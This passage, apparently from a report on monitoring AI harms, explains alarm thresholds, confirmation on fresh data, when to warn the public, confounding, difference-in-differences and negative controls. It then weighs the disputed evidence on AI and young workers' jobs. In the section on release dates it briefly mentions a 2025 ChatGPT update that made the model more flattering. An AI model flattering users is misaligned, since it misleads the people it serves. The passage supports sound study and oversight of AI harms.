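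### Requiring a rise to last

Many false alarms are brief. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have removed most of them, but it would also have delayed every real alarm.

For weekly data, a simple version of this rule raises an alarm only after two high weeks in a row. If the weeks are independent, an unchanged series has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the 1% limit two weeks in a row. The 200-series system would then have about one false alarm a year instead of 104. The table compares this rule with others for the rise in fraud reports from 100 to 120, assuming Poisson counts. The last row shows a rule that confirms each alarm on new data.

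| Rule | False alarms a year, 200 series | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One week above the 1% limit | 104 | 3 weeks |
| One week above the 0.01% limit | 1 | 25 weeks |
| Two weeks in a row above the 1% limit | 1 | 12 weeks |
| CUSUM, average run length of 10,400 weeks | 1 | 5 weeks |
| One week above the 5% limit, then confirmation on four new weeks | 5 | 6 weeks |

Requiring a high count to persist for two weeks is better than raising the threshold for a single week, but CUSUM detects harm faster than either. The two-week rule misses any harm that lasts only one week, however large, so it needs an exception for very high counts. It also works less well if high weeks tend to follow each other by chance. If 30% of false alarms continued into a second week, there would still be about 31 false alarms a year.

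### Merging related alarms

If a recession or a change in reporting raises 26 series at once, investigating each one separately would waste weeks. The team can merge alarms that start at about the same time and share a country, a product or a data source. New York's disease scan similarly counts overlapping clusters on successive days as one signal.

Merging repeated alarms reduces the work of handling them, though it doesn't make them more accurate. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that removing repeats might also make people more willing to respond to the remaining alarms.

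Grouping alarms can hide a real harm among alarms that have an innocent explanation. If suicides rise because of a chatbot during a recession, staff could file the alarm under "recession" and close it. Delphi tried grouping alerts and found that this hid important data, because nobody knew in advance which grouping would be useful. For example, deaths usually rise later than cases, so alarms about the two may belong to the same event even if they start weeks apart. A safer system would merge alarms only on the staff's screen, keep a separate detector for each series, and reopen the investigation if one series kept rising after the others had returned to normal.

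### Confirming an alarm on fresh data

A two-stage system uses a loose threshold to pick out candidate series and then tests each one again on new data. Staff see only the series that pass both tests.

If the first stage uses the 5% threshold, it produces 520 false candidates a year. The computer then waits four weeks and tests each candidate's total for those weeks at the 1% level. To pass, the fraud series would need 448 reports, compared with an expected 400. About five false candidates a year would pass. A real rise to 120 reports a week would pass 93% of the time. If five series changed in a year, nearly half of the alarms that reached staff would be real, compared with 3.7% under the single test at 1%.

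The second test must leave out the week that raised the first alarm. That week was selected because it was high, which can happen even if the series hasn't changed. If the four-week total included that week and three new ones, nearly 8% of false candidates would pass instead of 1%.

Confirmation takes at least four weeks, and a harm that ends in the meantime will probably fail the second test. CUSUM would be faster if the baseline were right. But if the baseline is too low, new data from the same source will confirm the false alarm. The best second test therefore uses a different source, such as hospital records to check a rise in complaints. The two sources should not be affected by the same publicity, or a single news story could raise both.

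### Matching the response to the alarm

Not every alarm needs a full investigation. A weak alarm could trigger automatic checks for duplicate records and changed definitions. A stronger one might get an hour of an analyst's time, and a confirmed rise in a serious outcome could lead to requests for company records. The threshold for each response can then depend on how much work the response takes, with a loose threshold for checks that take a computer a few seconds.

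Alarms about severe outcomes should reach an analyst sooner. If alarms from the 20 series tracking the most severe outcomes go straight to an analyst at the 1% threshold, about ten a year will be false, which a small team can manage. Alarms from the other 180 series can wait for confirmation.

In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took more than 14 minutes to confirm a quarter of the low-severity alarms. A monitoring team would likewise leave its lowest-level alarms until last, so a harm wrongly classified as minor could wait for months. A time limit for reviewing alarms at each level would help. There is little evidence on how well graded systems work. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts for prescribing have proved feasible only in single-site studies.

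### When to tell the public

A false public warning can damage trust in later ones, but here too the effect is often assumed. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models what happens if people become less willing to obey evacuation orders after false alarms, but does not measure how common this behaviour is. *VigiFlood* (2020) surveyed people about flood alerts, and 17.65% said they were less vigilant after one they saw as false. The percentages would fit a sample of only 34 people, and people's reported vigilance may differ from their behaviour.

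A warning about an AI product could also lead people to stop using something that helps them, or hurt a company that had done nothing wrong. The publicity would bring in more reports, which might look like confirmation.

Withholding an alarm can allow real harm to continue. A 5% rise in US suicides would mean about 47 extra deaths a week, so waiting four weeks for confirmation could result in nearly 190 more deaths if an earlier warning would have prevented them.

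A simple calculation can help to decide between the two. If a warning about a real harm would prevent an amount of harm $B$, and a false warning would cause an amount $F$, a warning does more good than harm on average when the probability that the harm is real exceeds

$$\frac{F}{B+F}$$

Suppose a warning would prevent 100 serious injuries if the harm is real, and do as much damage as 25 serious injuries if it is not. The warning is then justified only if the probability that the harm is real exceeds 20%. An unconfirmed alarm with a 3.7% chance of being real would not justify a warning, but an alarm from the two-stage system could. These probabilities are only about whether the outcome has risen, so a warning that blames a product also needs evidence that the product caused the rise.

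An agency can take a middle course between a warning and silence by announcing that it has seen a possible rise, saying how uncertain it is and explaining what it will check next. US regulators did this in January 2023 with a possible link between a COVID-19 vaccine and strokes, which later data did not support. Announcing early lets doctors and researchers look for the same pattern, but many people will remember only the first announcement.

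The company that makes a product should not decide alone whether to issue a warning, because it has a financial interest in not issuing one. It also often holds the only detailed records of use, so the agency that decides needs access to them. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* recommends that institutions agree in advance on the thresholds for pausing or withdrawing a medical AI system, and on who has the authority to act. It adds that a single hospital may see only part of a problem that affects every customer of the same supplier.

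The same reasoning favours a public agency that can combine data from several companies and countries and that adopts written criteria before any alarm. But an agency can be slow or give in to political pressure, so it could publish a log of all confirmed alarms after a fixed delay, including those it decided not to announce, to let outsiders check its decisions.

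## Deciding whether AI caused a detected change

The methods described so far limit how often a system reports a rise that did not happen, but they do not stop an analyst from blaming AI for a rise that something else caused. If new payment apps make fraud easier, for example, the resulting rise in fraud reports is real, and even a system that never raised a false alarm would flag it.

The usual reason a change is wrongly attributed to AI is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both AI use and the outcome. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do. Suppose they also buy more from online shops. If online shops become riskier, fraud will rise fastest among the heaviest chatbot users even if chatbots have nothing to do with it. Collecting more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading association.

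### Data errors and the pattern of the rise

An investigator should first rule out errors in the records, such as duplicates, a changed definition or a recently cleared backlog, because wrong counts would invalidate any later comparison.

Investigators can next check whether the rise is largest among the groups that use AI most. If chatbots are sending people to fraudulent investment sites, fraud reports should have risen most in the regions, age groups and occupations where people use chatbots most. The rise should also be mainly in investment fraud and not in stolen cards, and some victims should be able to produce the chatbot conversation that sent them to the site.

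*Difference-in-differences* is the standard way to compare groups over time. The table splits the running example's fraud reports between two sets of regions and gives weekly averages for the year before and the year after chatbots became popular.

| Regions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Light chatbot use | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | +10 |

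National reports rose by 20 a week, 15 of them in the heavy-use regions. Judging by the light-use regions, about five of those 15 would have come anyway, so chatbots may have caused the other ten.

The calculation relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both sets of regions would have changed equally without chatbots. Nobody can observe this directly, but earlier years provide some evidence. If reports in the heavy-use regions were already growing by five a year more than elsewhere, half of the estimate reflects a trend that began before chatbots. A badly chosen comparison group can also make an effect appear where none exists, as probably happened with the vaccine stroke signal of 2023.

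The estimate is also less certain than the rise itself. If the weekly variance is three times the mean and the weeks are independent, the national rise of 20 and the difference of 10 both have a standard error of about 3.6, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17. Even this interval is optimistic, because a single gang of fraudsters working in a few large cities could produce the same table.

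### Release dates

If a harm starts rising when an AI product appears, that is some evidence that the product caused the rise, and the evidence is stronger if the rise ends when the company withdraws the product. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering lasted only about a week, so a harm that rose and fell with it would have few other explanations. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* suggests using changes in safety filters or the law in the same way.

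The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much poorer test. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, call it a faulty natural experiment for studying jobs. The release sharply raised public awareness, but the models had been improving for years. From 2019 the length of task they could complete doubled roughly every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled closer to every three. Employers may also act on what they expect AI to do later, which would put the effect before the supposed cause. The evidence Frank and colleagues cite for this is weak, though, because employers in the experiment they describe changed their beliefs after seeing what AI could do, but not their hiring plans.

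### Outcomes that AI cannot affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the suspected cause cannot influence. If it rises along with the outcome being monitored, another factor is involved. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives two medical examples. Researchers studying flu vaccines used hospital stays for injuries as a negative control, and researchers comparing two blood thinners used ingrown nails. If vaccinated people had fewer injuries, the likely reason would be that healthier or more careful people tend to get vaccinated.

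An investigator can also use a negative control exposure, something that cannot cause the harm but spreads among the same people as AI. *Negative controls and how to use them* explains how to combine one with a negative control outcome. Suppose regions where more people own smartwatches also have more complaints about lost bank cards. Smartwatches don't make people lose cards, so an unmeasured factor must explain the link, and that factor may also distort the comparison of chatbots and fraud.

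*Empirical calibration*, which Schuemie and colleagues applied to vaccine data, uses dozens of negative controls at once. *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones* used 45 conditions that this class of antibiotics should not cause as its negative controls. The researchers ran the same analysis on each condition as on the outcomes they cared about. Since the true effect should be zero, any effect they found on these conditions was error.

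The analyst fits a distribution to these errors, with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ on the logarithmic scale. For an estimated relative risk $RR$ with a standard error of $\tau$, the calibrated test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\ln RR - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Suppose fraud reports rose by 20% between two years, so $\ln RR$ is 0.182, and $\tau$ is 0.033. An ordinary test divides $\ln RR$ by $\tau$ and gives a p-value of about one in 100 million. But suppose that complaints AI cannot affect typically rose by 8% over the same period ($m = 0.077$), with a spread of $s = 0.10$ beyond chance. The calibrated $z$ is then only 1.0, and the p-value is 0.16. With unlimited data, $\tau$ would shrink to zero, but the p-value would still be about 0.15, because $s$ measures errors in the method that more data would not reduce.

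In Schuemie and colleagues' H1N1 vaccine test, calibration alone removed 16 of the 26 false alarms that came from using the previous year's rates.

It is hard to find outcomes that AI cannot affect to use as controls. Drug researchers can look up a drug's known effects in product labels and the published literature, and *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes also checking each proposed control against databases of side-effect reports. AI has no comparable list of known effects. Even the number of recorded complaints about lost bank cards could change if a bank starts using a chatbot to record them.

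### Ambient and personal exposure

All these comparisons require knowing who was exposed to AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure comes from AI that other people and institutions use, such as programs that rank news feeds, score loan applications or prioritize patients in an emergency department, and it can be high even for someone who has never used a chatbot.

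The choice of whose AI use to measure can decide the result. If chatbots recommend fraudulent sites, victims' own use is the right measure. If criminals use AI to write better scam messages, people can become victims without using AI themselves. Comparing regions with high and low chatbot use could then show no difference, even if AI caused the entire rise in fraud.

Personal exposure to AI is hard to measure. Company records leave out everyone who does not use the product, which the paper compares to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Surveys include non-users, but people misjudge their own digital habits, and no nationally representative survey links AI use to health. Exposure also differs between people and over time, because a chatbot adapts to each user and the company keeps updating it.

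Users and non-users also differ in other ways. In a survey of 1,163 US adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education affects health and income independently of AI use. The outcome can also influence whether people use AI. The paper outlines a study of chatbots and depression among teenagers, in which those already prone to depression may be the ones who turn to chatbots for support.

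#### When almost everyone uses AI

As AI use spreads, no unexposed regions remain to serve as a comparison group. Suppose 80% of adults in the heavy-use regions and 20% in the light-use regions use chatbots, and that the extra fraud is proportional to use. Chatbots then cause about 13.3 extra reports a week in the heavy-use regions and 3.3 in the light-use regions, for a total of 16.7. The simple comparison gave only ten because it treated the light-use regions as unexposed.

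Now suppose use rises to 95% and 90% in the two regions. Chatbots then cause about 31 extra reports a week, nearly twice as many as before, but the difference between the regions falls to 0.8, which is too small to detect with a standard error of 3.6. The harm would show up only in the national total.

The few remaining non-users are a poor comparison group, since people who avoid a nearly universal technology are unusual. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research on workplaces where almost everyone uses chatbots. It found no measurable effect on earnings, and the pay gap between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT.

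Investigators can still compare heavy users with light users, or one version of a product with the next. The best comparison would come from the company withholding each major update from a random sample of users for a few months, because users with and without the update would then be similar on average in other ways. Even this would miss harm that reaches people through other people's use of the product.

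### Young and white-collar workers

Employment is the most closely studied case of a possible AI harm in official and company records, and economists disagree about it.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The researchers extended the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

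This is a frozen baseline with its trend extended, and such baselines are sensitive to small errors in the trend. Over nearly seven years, an error of about 0.7 percentage points in the yearly growth rate would account for the entire gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. That comparison comes closer to testing the effect of AI, although the average includes the boom years.

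#### The payroll evidence

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a more detailed design. Its data come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. The table compares employment changes from November 2022 to June 2026.

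| Age | Two most exposed groups | Three least exposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| 35–49 | about +10% | between +5% and +16% |

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A slump in the whole software industry, for example, should have hurt older workers too, but they show no comparable gap. The study finds no general loss of jobs, since total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap among the young comes from reduced hiring, as in the Burning Glass report.

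Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim this proves that AI is the cause. They test rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The next table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations among workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Difference in growth, percentage points |
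|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged the training of recent graduates, education is a confounder and the smaller gap is the better estimate, but if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can hardly settle this, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. However, the gap also appears in jobs that few graduates do, which worse university teaching can't easily explain.

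The strongest evidence that AI caused the change is that the change varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with the chatbot Claude to separate occupations where people hand tasks over to AI from those where they work alongside it. Employment growth among young workers was 9.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, or 8.4 points lower using later records. Working alongside AI had no significant effect. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

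#### Objections and replies

Frank and colleagues object to the timing. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures, by state and broad occupation. The risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. A model that ignores interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after the release, but the effect is no longer significant once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. They also analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT.

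Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged early. In their data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost 30. They attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and count the other 17 as a new decline. That decline continued after interest rates had stopped rising and started to fall.

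Neither side's treatment of interest rates is conclusive. Rates rose in 2022 and stayed high for much of the period after ChatGPT's release, so their effects are hard to separate from those of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their interest-rate measure comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Frank and colleagues' claims data largely miss new graduates, who often cannot claim benefits, and their graduate data end in 2024.

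Remote work is the other main possible cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The article also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs they could do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in graduates' unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also exists in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

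The payroll sample also may not represent the country, since it contains few small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the 95% interval includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and attribute part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the survey weights its respondents. They also acknowledge that after they improved their data processing, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to modelling choices.

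#### Studies of new graduates

Studies of graduates also disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey to examine the summer of 2026, when the newest graduates were looking for work. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among the young graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. Their unemployment rate was nearly two points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not searching, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

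This is evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, so their baseline already includes any harm that built up in those years. Unemployment also excludes graduates who settle for worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates of the most exposed subjects, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because of moves into lower-paying industries.

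The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is a difference-in-differences argument, and it is weaker if the comparison group is exposed too. That may be the case here, because many clerks and receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI, have no degree.

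Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* points out that recent graduates' lead in employment over other workers was shrinking before ChatGPT's release. The lead peaked at 12.1 points in the summer of 2021, fell by 0.6 points before the release, and fell by another point in the year after it. The same figures could therefore be used to argue for or against an effect of AI.

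There is good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in occupations exposed to AI at large American firms. AI is a plausible cause of part of this decline, mainly because the losses vary with the type of AI use and have kept growing. How much AI contributed is very uncertain because of the education adjustment and the much smaller gap in the government survey.

### Choosing the cause after the alarm

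An investigator who starts from an alarm and looks for an AI product to blame will nearly always find one. If companies release 20 notable models or features a year at random times, a randomly chosen date has a 79% chance of falling within four weeks after a release. People can blame AI tools even when the dates don't fit, as in the deepfake study, where the suspected tools appeared more than a year after the break.

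An analyst can also search for an effect in less obvious ways. Five measures of AI exposure, four age bands and three possible start dates allow 60 comparisons. If these were independent and AI had no effect, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The actual chance is lower because the comparisons overlap, but reporting only the most significant one still makes its p-value misleading.

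One safeguard is to repeat the analysis with false release dates. If 30 out of 100 arbitrary dates give a jump as large as the one at the real date, the real jump is not unusual. Another is to write down the suspected causes and their expected effects before examining the data, and then test them on new data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study has partly passed such a test. When they first reported the gap in August 2025, it was 15% by their current measure. With another year of data it rose to 19%, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke of the first dataset. The extra data do not identify the cause, and the researchers have since changed their headline measure from an estimate adjusted for events at each firm to the simpler comparison.

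Interest rates and remote work are also after-the-fact explanations, and they should be tested in the same way as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month, so economists who favor each explanation could publish their predictions before the class of 2027 starts looking for work. If AI is responsible, the gap should grow most in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to it, including occupations that can't be done from home. If remote work is responsible, the gap should follow the share of jobs that are remote, regardless of how much AI is used.
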